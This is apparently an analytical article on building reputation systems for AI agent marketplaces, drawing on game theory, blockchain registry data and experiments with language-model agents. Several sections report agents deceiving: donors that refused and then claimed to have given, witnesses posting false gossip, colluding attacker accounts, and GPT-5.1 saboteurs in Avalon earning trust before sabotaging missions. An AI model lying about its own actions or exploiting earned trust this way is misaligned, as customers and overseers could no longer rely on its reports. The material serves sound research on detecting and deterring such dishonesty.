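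### Letting an agent contest an entry

Even a low rate of wrong entries can cause many mostly honest agents to be flagged. If checks wrongly condemn one true report in 20, an agent that is honest 95% of the time appears honest only 90% of the time. The rule of five false reports in 44 would then flag about 43% of such agents instead of 7%.

The platform can fix most of this by repeating a failed check before recording it. If the second check also errs one time in 20, independently of the first, both will wrongly fail a true report only one time in 400. The rule then flags about 8% of the better agents. The second check should use different tests or a different checker.

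The operator should see the evidence and have a fixed period to reply before an entry affects the agent's score. Guilty agents will contest their entries too, so the platform could charge a fee for each appeal and refund it if the appeal succeeds. The platform should keep the original verdict alongside any correction, so later customers can see whether a checker often makes mistakes.

### What happens when customers give the ratings

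Collecting customers' ratings takes less work than running checks, but customers don't always rate honestly. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, urged users in 1998 to leave negative feedback when it was deserved. Users were apparently holding back for fear of a bad rating in return. In another case, after a mishap, a seller sent the buyer more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment.

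These anecdotes from eBay's early years show two ways such pressure can raise scores, but not how much it raised them overall. Where both sides rate each other, a platform can reduce retaliation by keeping ratings secret until both are in. It should also forbid payments for ratings, although agents could arrange them elsewhere. If inflation gives almost every agent top marks, buyers can't tell good agents from mediocre ones.

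### Identity systems for agents today

Existing standards can identify an agent in some respects, but they provide little information about its honesty. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, an agent describes itself on an agent card so that others can find it. A card can carry a digital signature, but the abilities listed on it are still self-reports.

SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, issues short-lived certificates to programs after checking where and how they run. Otsuka and colleagues consider it the most mature of these systems, but it can't show what a program will do next. OAuth, which lets a person authorise software to act for them, works well for one step of delegation but not for a chain of agents delegating to other agents.

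Many organisations don't tell their own agents apart. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% treat agents as having separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If five agents use the same key, a log can't show which one deleted a file.

ERC-8004 is the most direct attempt at a public reputation system for agents. It started on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and has three registries. The first gives each agent an identity linked to a file describing its services, the second stores ratings, and the third is for independent checks of agents' work. Xiong, Li and colleagues collected all the identity and rating records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). The registry for independent checks was not yet in use on any of the three blockchains.

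| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

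An agent's owner can't rate it from the account that owns it, but can open another account and use that. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as Sybils if their accounts got their first money from the same account. This could wrongly flag unrelated people who used the same service. However, the largest flagged groups also rated many agents in sequence with the same few scores and labels, which looks automated.

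For agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

The scores are easy to distort. Reviewers can enter almost any number, and some enter revenue in dollars while others give marks out of 5 or 100. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Even if scores were limited to 0–100, one extra rating of 100 would raise the typical agent's average to 90.

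Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, proof that a transaction took place, a limit on each reviewer's influence, and a median or trimmed average. The median works for marks out of 100 but not for a record of true and false reports, because an agent that is honest 95% of the time and one that is honest 55% of the time both have a median of "true".

Customers can withdraw a rating, which marks it as withdrawn but doesn't delete it, and anyone can attach a reply. The identities are transferable tokens, so an owner can sell an agent's name together with its ratings. Friedman and Resnick cite an economic model by Steven Tadelis in which skilled sellers pass their names to less skilled ones, making reputations less informative but not worthless. A platform that allows sales should therefore show customers when an agent's identity last changed owners.

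### Who was behind the accounts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, and earn reputation points called karma. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz reports that it found the site's database open to anyone. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site didn't check whether an "agent" was an AI or limit how fast someone could register agents.

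In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate which accounts acted on their own. The agents' software activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person is intervening. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. Timing is indirect evidence, and it did not match the other signs of human involvement that Li examined, such as promotional language. Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments.

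*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers the site until the end of March and notes that the site still did not verify whether accounts were autonomous.

Reputations on Moltbook were also easy to steal. The database that Wiz found contained the secret key for every agent, including one with 502,223 karma. Anyone who copied that key could have posted as that agent, with its reputation. A reputation system therefore needs a way to cancel a stolen key, return the name to its owner, and mark the reports the thief may have sent.

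## Letting agents tell one another what they have seen

A platform checks only a sample of reports, but every customer's agent learns something about how its own job turned out. If these agents tell one another, a coding agent that lies to one customer may lose others too. Most experiments on gossip among AI agents measure whether gossip makes the agents help each other, which is easier to score than honesty. One experiment also let the agents lie about what they had done.

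### The donation game

In the donation game, one player, the donor, can incur a cost c to give another player, the recipient, a larger benefit b. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, a donation makes the pair 4 better off in total but leaves the donor 1 worse off. The two never meet again, so the recipient cannot reciprocate a donation or punish a refusal.

The donor may still have a reason to give if later partners help only those who have helped others. This is called indirect reciprocity. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, work out when it pays. Players alternate between donor and recipient, and everyone helps a recipient unless someone has reported it for refusing. Let δ again be the weight a player gives to the next round. A player that always gives pays c now, receives b next round, pays c in the round after, and so on. This is worth

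−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c) / (1 − δ²)

A player that refuses pays nothing and never receives anything, so its total is 0. Giving is at least as good when

δ ≥ c / b

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the minimum δ is 0.2. Giving is worth 2 in total at δ = 0.5 but loses about 0.5 at δ = 0.1.

This assumes that everyone hears of every refusal. Suppose instead that each later donor has heard with probability s. A player that always refuses then still collects some donations, and giving is the better choice only when δ ≥ c / (sb). If half of the donors hear, the minimum δ rises to 0.4. If a fifth hear, it rises to 1, so any player that values the future even slightly less than the present will refuse.

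The result also depends on nobody knowing which round is the last. In a known last round, the donor refuses to give because a good reputation can no longer benefit it. Everyone can foresee this, so giving in the round before brings no later reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A coding agent whose operator will retire it on a known date has a similar reason to stop protecting its reputation.

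### Why it matters who was refused

The players also need a rule for judging one another. Under the simplest, image scoring, a player's reputation rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, whoever the recipient is. Other rules also consider the recipient's reputation, or standing. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight rules, now known as the "leading eight", that can keep cooperation stable. Two of them, Simple Standing and Stern Judging, differ only in how they treat a donor who helps someone with a bad name:

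| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a recipient with a good name | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a recipient with a good name | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a recipient with a bad name | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a recipient with a bad name | Bad | Good | Good |

Suppose a coding agent has cheated three customers, and a translation agent now refuses to work with it. Under image scoring, this refusal hurts the translation agent's reputation as much as refusing an honest partner would. The translation agent could better protect its reputation by helping the cheat, and if every agent reasons this way, none will punish cheats. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) notes that theorists found image scoring unstable under evolution, and that rules that consider the recipient's standing were meant to allow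 justified punishment.

The printed proof in Zhu and colleagues' paper has the same problem. In it, recipients report only whether the donor gave, and donors refuse anyone reported to have refused. A donor that refuses a cheat therefore gets a bad name itself. At δ = 0.5, helping the cheat and keeping a good name is worth 2, while refusing is worth 0, so the threat to refuse cheats is not credible. The problem goes away if donors are excused for refusing players with a bad name, because a donor that refuses a cheat then saves 1 and keeps its good name.

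A marketplace needs the same exception. If a retailer withholds its fee because the coding agent lied about the tests, a message that mentions only the missing payment will make the retailer look like the cheat. The message should name both parties, give the reason, and link to a record of what the retailer knew at the time.

People may judge others by simpler rules than the theory recommends. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2001 experiment by Manfred Milinski and others as evidence that rules based on the act alone explain human behaviour better. It also cites a 2007 experiment by Ralf Sommerfeld and others on gossip as an alternative to direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity.

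### Nine agents and a public log

Zhu and colleagues tested gossip among language models with a system called ALIGN, which gives agents three roles. The actor decides whether to give. The witness, who is the recipient in the donation game, sees the decision and posts a message about it. The audience is everyone else, who did not see what happened but can read the message. The witness chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and writes up to 150 words. The messages stay in a public log, which agents read before they act.

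In each run, nine agents played 36 rounds, enough for every pair to meet once. The instructions told each agent to care only about its own payoff, said that the game would continue indefinitely, and set δ at 0.99. The researchers ran the game five times with each of eight models. They also tried it without messages, and with witnesses who could post only a 0 or a 1. In one version of the 0-or-1 game, the instructions said that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning. In the other, they gave the numbers no meaning. The table shows how often donors gave:

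| Model | No messages | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, agreed meaning | Written messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 20% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 87% | 100% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 10% | 81% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 3% | 56% | 73% |
| Qwen3 | 0% | 19% | 36% | 69% |
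| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 26% | 47% | 60% |

Written gossip made every model more generous. Agreeing on what signals meant also mattered a great deal. Without that agreement, an o4-mini donor refused to give, reasoning that nobody could enforce anything with undefined signals. Coding firms create the same confusion when their agents mean different things by "done".

The evidence that written messages work better than well-defined labels is weaker. Four models gave less often with labels, but the other four gave as often or slightly more often. With only five runs per model, the averages for Qwen3 and Gemini are too uncertain to say that written messages made them give more often.

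Some models responded to incentives much as the theory predicts. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.1, below the minimum of 0.2, DeepSeek Reasoner stopped giving and o4-mini gave 1% of the time. When the instructions announced a last round, DeepSeek Reasoner gave nothing and o4-mini gave 2% of the time, even with gossip. GPT-4o Mini gave at least 96% of the time in both situations, although a selfish player should have refused. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent that behaves well in a trial is doing so to protect its reputation. The agent may give regardless of its reputation, and its operator could replace it with a model that gives only when it benefits from doing so.

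The researchers also built a small market, which is closer to the retailer's situation. Six sellers each chose whether to make a good product or a cheap, bad one, and six buyers chose an expensive customised version, a basic version or nothing. A seller earned 2 on a good customised product and 3 on a bad one, while the buyer gained 3 from the good one and nothing from the bad one. When buyers could post reviews, DeepSeek Reasoner's sellers made good products 99% of the time, up from 11%, and its buyers chose the customised version 95% of the time, up from 8%. But among GPT-4o Mini agents, reviews left total earnings unchanged, and sellers still made good products only 13% of the time.

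### False gossip and colluding attackers

Witnesses did not always tell the truth. In one case, a Gemini agent saw a player refuse to give, then praised the player for cooperating. In another, a Qwen3 agent received a donation, then publicly condemned the donor for refusing. The researchers did nothing to stop such messages, so the high rates of giving in the main experiment occurred despite some false gossip.

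They then added two attackers who never gave, praised each other and accused the regular agents of refusing to give. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Agents compared the accusations with their own experience, discounted the false ones and gave less to the attackers. This works when everyone soon meets most of the group. A purchasing agent that has never dealt with any of the parties has no experience to check accusations against, and a dishonest operator can easily create more than two accounts.

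### When agents could lie about their own acts

In the version most relevant to self-reports, donors could also post a message about what they had done, so a donor could refuse to give and then claim it had given. The recipient still posted its own account, and the audience could read both.

Zhu and colleagues counted a report as honest if it matched what the donor had done. They included rounds in which the donor gave and had nothing to hide, so a generous model would score well even if it lied about every refusal. The last column below estimates how many refusals each model admitted, assuming that every donor that gave said so:

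| Model | Gave, only recipients report | Gave, donors report too | Honest reports | Refusals admitted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% | Never refused |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% | About half |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 91% | Almost none |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% | About two thirds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 73% | 88% | Just over half |
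| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% | About a third |
| Qwen3 | 69% | 0% | 36% | 36% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% | Almost none |

The estimates change the ranking. DeepSeek Reasoner's perfect score doesn't show whether it would admit a refusal, because it never refused. GPT-4o Mini told the truth in 91% of its reports but, like LLaMA, apparently lied about nearly all of its refusals. The two models differ in how often they refused. The estimate for o4-mini rests on only about ten refusals. A platform could similarly mistake a coding agent for honest because 91% of its reports are true, when the other 9% cover every job it failed.

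The models' written reasoning gives some idea of why they lied or didn't. DeepSeek Reasoner argued that refusing would save it 1 now but lose it later donations, so it should give and say so truthfully. A Qwen3 donor in the first round expected the recipient to expose it, but still decided to refuse and lie because listeners with no earlier record might not know which of the two to believe. No Qwen3 agent gave anything in any of the five runs, so all the Qwen3 agents ended with nothing.

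Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation among most models when donors can lie, and that the models that lied most earned less in the long run. Most models did give more than they had without any messages, but three of the eight gave far less than when only recipients reported. LLaMA fell from 94% to 15%, Kimi from 73% to 22% and Qwen3 from 69% to 0%. For these three, letting donors report too seems to have undone most or all of the gain from gossip.

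The ability to lie may not be the only cause. Kimi and Qwen3 also stopped giving entirely when the researchers removed the step where agents reflected on their experience, and LLaMA fell to 58% when the instructions left out some game theory hints. These models may be sensitive to almost any change in their instructions.

The lower earnings don't show that lying is a bad strategy for a single agent. In each run all nine agents used the same model, so agents that tended to refuse and lie dealt only with others like themselves, and all of them earned less. A platform's designer needs to know whether one liar among eight honest agents earns more than they do, because if it does, operators will copy it.

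The game also made lies unusually easy to expose. Every act had a witness who knew what had happened and could tell the others without losing anything. In real work, a retailer's agent may not discover for weeks that the checkout page rejects Japanese postcodes, and by then it may have no reason to report it. The game also had no honest mistakes, since a donor knows whether it gave, whereas a coding agent can sincerely believe that a faulty repair works. The groups were small, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

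Witnesses also have little incentive to be honest. In the theoretical model, a recipient earns the same whatever it says about the donor, so it has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. A real customer might lie to get a refund, or so that its competitors hire a bad coding agent.

Lin and colleagues studied an agent that learns to gossip for its own benefit. The agent is a learning program, not a language model, and it plays the donation game and posts a score for each donor it meets. It estimates how each gift and score will change other players' reputations, and how those changes will eventually affect its own payoff. One of its partners gave more when its own and the recipient's reputations were high, and the other never gave. The program learned to give to the two partners differently and to score them differently, and it earned 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. When players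 could not meet again, it earned only 79%. It then gained little by telling donors apart, so it gave them all the same score, which was useless to listeners.

### Agents that prefer to praise

Gossip can also fail because agents avoid saying anything bad. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes RepuNet, a system in which 20 agents running on GPT-4o Mini briefly describe each partner and score it from −1 to 1. The agents can pass on gossip after a meeting, and they choose whom to keep dealing with. In one scenario, where they decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, about 90% of the gossip was positive, whereas the Ju/'hoansi criticised far more often than they praised.

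ALIGN's agents show a milder form of this. They usually praised donors who gave. When a donor refused, reasoning models mostly criticised it, while ordinary chat models mostly posted neutral comments. This may be partly because companies train chat models to be polite. If customers' agents readily praise good work but describe bad work neutrally, a buyer will struggle to learn which coding agents to avoid.

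Ren, Fu and colleagues also removed parts of RepuNet to see which ones mattered. The figures are rates of cooperation at the end of the experiment:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The investment game tests a kind of self-report. One agent promises how it will divide the proceeds, another decides whether to invest, and the first then keeps or breaks its promise. Nearly all of these deals succeeded with the full system, compared with about a sixth when agents had neither gossip nor reputations.

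Gossip itself added only two to four percentage points, which could be chance. Agents that can remember their partners and drop the bad ones may have little need to hear about them from others. The gossip was also mostly positive, so it may have contained little useful information. In ALIGN, gossip made a large difference because no pair met twice and agents could not learn about a partner from experience. Gossip is therefore most likely to help on a platform where customers rarely hire the same agent again.

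### Reputation compared with contracts

CoopEval lets a designer compare reputation with other ways of making agents cooperate. The models' scores, where 1 means that everyone cooperated, were:

| Rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further rules | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners shown too | 0.227 |
| Reputation, with partners' own recent moves shown | 0.321 |
| Same partners over many rounds | 0.587 |
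| Mediator | 0.695 |
| Contract | 0.801 |

One of its games, the prisoner's dilemma, shows how contracts and mediators work. Two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3, so each does better by defecting. Suppose they sign a contract that makes any defector pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

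A mediator moves for any player that asks it to. It can announce that it will cooperate if both players delegate to it and defect if only one does, so a player risks nothing by delegating. In CoopEval, the models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use.

The models made poor use of reputation. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Against partners who had just defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. Giving them more information made the results worse, although in theory they need it to tell justified punishment from cheating. Tewolde suggests that the agents had histories but no shared way to interpret them, and describes the ranking as a starting point.

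ALIGN's results with undefined signals fit this explanation. But ALIGN also made cooperation more attractive, since a gift of 1 was worth 5 to the recipient, compared with only 2 in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. ALIGN's agents also gave much more weight to the future, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from written gossip.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. Scores under contracts, mediators and repeated play all rose above 0.99. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation.

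Enforcing a contract still requires someone to establish what each player did. In CoopEval, the game program has a record of every move, so it can enforce payments automatically. A retailer can promise to pay when the tests pass, but someone has to run the tests. Contracts are therefore best for results that a platform can check, while gossip is more useful for things that only a customer will notice, such as a fault that appears after payment.

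### A good name that means nothing

Agents can also rely on reputations that contain no useful information. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play Avalon, a game in which a few players secretly try to sabotage the group's missions. In the main series, the same five agents played 50 games. After each game, they learned who the saboteurs had been and wrote notes about one another that they could read in later games.

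The two agents with the best reputations after 20 games joined mission teams 46% more often in the remaining games than the two with the worst. But each game assigned roles at random, so a player's record could not show whether it was a saboteur in the current game. All five agents also ran on the same model, so their reputations probably depended largely on which roles they had drawn. Some agents recognized the problem, and one warned the others that relying on past games "can be a trap".

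Each group had only two agents, so the better-known pair may also have had luckier roles in the later games. Still, the result is another reason to compare agents' reputations with their performance on trial tasks.

Ellawela also found signs that agents that reason longer are better at exploiting trust. Saboteurs let early missions succeed, to win trust before sabotaging later ones, in 9 of 12 games with medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 games with low effort and none of the six low-effort games in the same experiment. The samples are small, but a coding agent could use the same tactic by building up a perfect record on small repairs before lying about a large one.

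### Choices for the designer

**Public or private messages.** Public messages reach more future partners than private ones, so an agent caught lying has more to lose. In the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, private gossip that reaches only a fifth of later donors gives a selfish player no reason to help. The accused agent can also see a public message and correct it. However, customers may keep quiet if they fear retaliation or would have to reveal confidential details. A platform could publish the verdict and the type of job, and show the customer's name and files only to whoever reviews a dispute. Reading every message before each deal would be impractical on a large platform, so Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents retrieve only the messages about their current partner.

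An agent can report what it has seen with a label or a written reason. A platform can count labels, but only if customers' agents use them in the same way, so it should define each one, for example "claimed that tests passed, but no test ran". A written reason can cover cases that the labels don't, such as a retailer that withheld payment because of a lie, but it can also contain a prompt injection. The safest arrangement is probably a required label with a link to the evidence, and a short explanation that other agents see only when they ask for it.

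**Whether claimants may reply.** An agent that can't reply has no defence against a false accusation. But in ALIGN, three models gave much less once donors could describe their own acts, and a Qwen3 agent counted on listeners not knowing whom to believe. A platform can reduce this confusion by recording the claimant's report before the customer comments, labelling each message with its author's role, and requiring any reply to cite evidence. A reply should never cancel the customer's message.

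When the two accounts conflict, at least one is wrong, so the platform should check that job and record the result against whichever party made the false statement. It still needs to check a random sample of jobs where the accounts agree, because the customer may have missed a fault, or the same operator may run both agents.

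## Where enforcement by gossip fails

Gossip deters a false report only if someone notices it and tells the truth about it, and if the agents who hear then treat the claimant differently. This can go wrong in at least eight ways, and spreading more messages fixes only some of them:

| What goes wrong | Does more gossip help? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw the act | No | Logs and random checks |
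| Witnesses keep quiet or lie | Rarely | Forgiveness, and a register of jobs |
| Several agents lie together | Only if it comes from independent witnesses | Proof of each job, and checks of disputed claims |
| Honest listeners disagree about an agent | Yes | A shared verdict |
| Messages change as agents pass them on | No | A link to the original report |
| The community is too large or mobile | Partly | A searchable record, and a court |
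| Exclusion is no threat | No | Deposits and fines |
| The group's norm is bad | No, it makes things worse | Rules and audits from outside |

### When nobody saw the act

The simplest failure occurs in the donation game when only the donor and recipient see what the donor does and neither can tell anyone. Zhu and colleagues prove that a selfish donor should then refuse every time, however long the game lasts. Gossip can change this only if there is a witness. For example, a retailer's agent usually can't tell whether a coding agent copied the retailer's customer records, so it has nothing to report.

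In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) studied programs that learn by trial and error. In one game, 15 agents sat at tables of five, which were redrawn at random every round. Each agent formed an opinion of its tablemates from what they did, then averaged its opinions with those of other agents. The agents learned to defect when there were no reputations, but cooperated in about 95% of rounds when there were. How far their opinions spread made little difference. Wu suggests that agents soon met so much of the group that they learned little more from gossip.

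Wu's agents had an artificial reason to behave well, because the score they learned to maximise included their own reputation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that gossip would lead agents to protect their reputations without that reward.

In a second game, Harvest, agents collected apples that stopped growing back wherever someone had picked them all. An agent could see only five squares in each direction, so it often came across a bare patch without knowing who had stripped it. Wu's rules required it to lower its opinion of every agent in sight. Collective blame puts some pressure on agents that act unseen, but it also harms innocent ones. A platform would get the same effects if it marked down every agent with access to a leaked file.

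A designer can estimate how many false claims gossip misses by comparing complaints with random checks. If customers complain about 1% of coding jobs but checks find false claims in 8%, gossip misses about seven in eight of them. The designer can then show the evidence to the customers involved and ask whether they already knew. If they didn't, the platform needs better logs, and if they did, it has to find out why they didn't complain.

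### Why a victim may protect a cheat

A victim may have a reason to keep quiet even if it doesn't fear retaliation. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, explain why with an example of three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, each of whom works with the other two. Each pair meets at random times, unseen by the third person, and each partner chooses how much effort to make. An effort of a lowers that partner's own payoff by a² and raises the other's by a + a². If both make effort a, each gains a, but someone who makes no effort while the other makes effort a gains a + a².

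Let λ be the average number of times a pair meets per period, r the rate at which people discount the future, and a the level of effort. Suppose that if Ann shirks on Bob, she loses only her future meetings with him. She gains a² at once and loses meetings worth λa/r, so she will work as long as a is no more than λ/r. If λ and r are both 1, the highest effort the pair can sustain is 1. If Carol automatically learned that Ann had shirked and shunned her too, Ann would lose twice as much by shirking, and the highest effort would be 2.

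But Carol learns about it only if Bob tells her. Ann might meet Carol first and shirk on her as well, which lowers the highest effort to 1.25 even if Bob always tells the truth.

Bob also has a reason to hide what happened. Suppose Ann has shirked on him, and the rule is to shun a known shirker forever. If Bob tells Carol, they both shun Ann. Bob and Carol then have only their own partnership to lose, so their effort falls to 1, and the partnership is worth 2 to Bob (1 today and 1 from later meetings). If he says nothing, Carol will make an effort of 1.25, and Bob can shirk on her and gain 1.25 + 1.25², or about 2.8, which is more than he gets by telling her.

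Ali and Miller prove that because of this temptation, permanent ostracism can't achieve more than each pair could achieve on its own. People in their model can hide evidence but not invent it, so the problem arises even without lies. Giving people more chances to talk doesn't solve it.

Forgiveness can give Bob a reason not to cheat Carol while Ann is being shunned. If Ann will eventually return, Bob can look forward to working with her again, but if he cheats Carol, the others will shun him, perhaps until well after Ann is back. In a group of n people, temporary ostracism can do strictly better than permanent ostracism whenever r < 2λ(n − 3). With λ and r both equal to 1, four people are enough. The scheme in the proof requires each person to be forgiven at a separate, random time. It fails if everyone returns at once, because Bob's exclusion would then end when Ann's does.

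This argument is mathematical, and agents built on language models may not calculate as Bob does. Still, it strengthens the case for letting agents recover. In the earlier example, limiting exclusion to 20 periods raised the minimum check rate from 34% to 45%. If forgiveness also encouraged more victims to speak, so that 80% of future partners heard about a lie instead of 50%, the minimum would fall back to 34%.

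Another remedy is a public register of meetings, where both partners sign and time-stamp their intention to work together before they start. Carol can then ask Bob for the record of his meeting with Ann and, if he won't show it, infer that something went wrong. Even permanent ostracism works with such a register, but only if the record proves what each partner did. If it proves only that they met, Ann and Bob would both rather claim that all went well.

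A platform could register each job when it begins and attach the test results when it ends. Registered jobs with no results would suggest that some victims had stayed silent.

### Witnesses who fear the consequences

A witness may also keep quiet because it expects trouble. Gossip is a low-effort way to punish someone, but *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* points out that it carries a risk if the target finds out who spoke.

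The Enga of Papua New Guinea show how milder penalties might encourage witnesses to speak. They can take disputes to formal courts, which punish offenders, or to village courts, which mostly order compensation. In *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts*, Wiessner (2020) reports that people outside the towns seldom use the formal courts, partly because witnesses are afraid to testify. In village courts, witnesses stepped forward in 24% of the 311 cases she analysed, and in another 36% the accused or both sides accepted responsibility. In marriage cases, she says, people spoke willingly because they knew that the settlement would repair the damage and that revenge against them was unlikely.

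The two kinds of court also differ in cost and rules of evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of milder penalties. But a platform could reasonably expect more complaints about a coding agent if the usual result were a refund and a period of extra checks rather than exclusion. Hiding the complainant's name may not be enough, because the accused operator will often recognise the job.

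### How often people lie when they gossip

*Truth, Lies and Gossip* (Peters and Fonseca, 2020) measured lies directly in a trust game played by 320 people in groups of 16. An investor could send up to ten tokens to an "agent", here a human player, who received three times as many and decided how many to return. The investor then sent a message to the agent's next investor, stating how many tokens the investor had sent and how many the agent had returned. The true figures stayed on the screen, so an incorrect message was probably deliberate.

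About 26% of messages were false. Every player had a colour, red or blue, and in half of the groups the investors of the colour that earned more won a bonus. The table shows the share of false messages:

| | Sent to own colour | Sent to other colour |
|---|---|---|
| Colours competing for a bonus | 20% | 43% |
| No competition | 21% | 19% |

Competition doubled the rate of lies to rivals, but about a fifth of messages were false even when the sender had nothing to gain. Investors made some allowance for false messages. Without competition, they sent about 5.2 more tokens to an agent reported to have returned half the tokens than to one reported to have returned none. With competition, the difference was 3.4 tokens when the report came from their own side and 1.7 when it came from a rival.

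The lies did not noticeably make agents less trustworthy. Agents returned 34% of their tokens when investors competed and 37% when they did not, a difference that chance could explain. Apparently, they still believed that investors were acting on the gossip. The agents never saw the messages, did not know that investors were competing, and played only 20 rounds. An AI agent that tries out small lies on many customers could discover much faster that nobody acts on the gossip.

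Some of the lies were also fairly harmless. Investors said they exaggerated to reward a good agent, punish a bad one or help the next investor. They reversed the truth, calling a good agent bad or a bad one good, to harm the next investor. Peters and Fonseca found that, among investors who dealt with trustworthy agents, those who acted on the truth earned more than those who acted on reversals. Without competition, investors did as well with exaggerations as with the truth.

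Exaggeration does more damage on a platform, because a buyer comparing two good coding agents needs to know how good each one is. The platform should ask for facts it can compare with the job's record, and look for customers who describe the same agent differently to partners and to competitors. More messages from agents with the same motive to lie would not help.

### When several agents lie together

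A single accuser may be mistaken or jealous, so listeners often wait to hear from another. Wiessner estimates that competition or jealousy prompted about 30% of Ju/'hoan gossip, but people openly rejected only 6% of criticism as jealous accusations. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* considers cross-checking several sources as one way to make gossip credible.

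Suppose 8% of coding agents are cheats. Customers complain about 90% of the cheats they deal with, and wrongly complain about 5% of honest agents. After one complaint, the chance that the agent is a cheat is

(0.08 × 0.9) / (0.08 × 0.9 + 0.92 × 0.05)

or 61%. A second, independent complaint raises it to 97%. If the two customers agreed beforehand to make the same accusation, the second complaint adds nothing and the chance stays at 61%, or falls lower if such plots are common. Mutual praise creates the same problem in reverse.

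Repeated sharing can give a small group of liars more influence. Wu's agents average their opinions at every step, and Wu assumes that they report those opinions truthfully. Suppose that three of the 14 agents judging a rival always give it −1, the worst possible opinion, while the other 11 start at 0.8. Averaging across the whole group lowers the honest agents' opinion to 0.41 after one round, 0.11 after two, and −0.13 after three. If nobody sees the rival do anything new, their opinion keeps falling towards −1, because every round averages in the liars' unchanged −1.

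An agent should therefore store what it has seen separately from what it has heard, and pass on only what it has seen. The platform can count each original witness once, however many agents repeat the message. Unlike ALIGN's agents, newcomers can't compare accusations with their own experience, so these measures matter most for them.

One warning sign is a group of agents that praise one another and accuse the same competitor, especially if few of their messages concern a registered job. The platform can then check a random sample of the competitor's jobs. If the results contradict the accusations, it should also give less weight to the accusers' earlier messages about other agents.

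### When honest listeners disagree

Gossip can fail even if nobody lies. In theory, the "leading eight" rules keep cooperation stable when everyone has the same opinion of each agent. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues modeled individuals who judge for themselves, miss some events and misread others, and found that most of the eight rules were no longer stable.

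Suppose a coding agent lies to a customer. A translation agent and a bookshop's agent hear about it, but a florist's agent doesn't. When the translation agent refuses to work with the coding agent, the bookshop's agent approves. The florist's agent thinks the translation agent has turned away an honest partner, so it refuses to deal with the translation agent. The bookshop's agent then thinks worse of the florist's agent for shunning an honest agent. All three are following the same rule in good faith. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes this process, in which people who disagree about someone go on to interpret that person's later dealings differently.

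Under Stern Judging, which approves of helping good agents and refusing bad ones, small errors eventually make opinions worthless. Suppose two observers each misread an act 2% of the time, independently. The chance that exactly one of them misreads it is

e = 2 × 0.02 × 0.98

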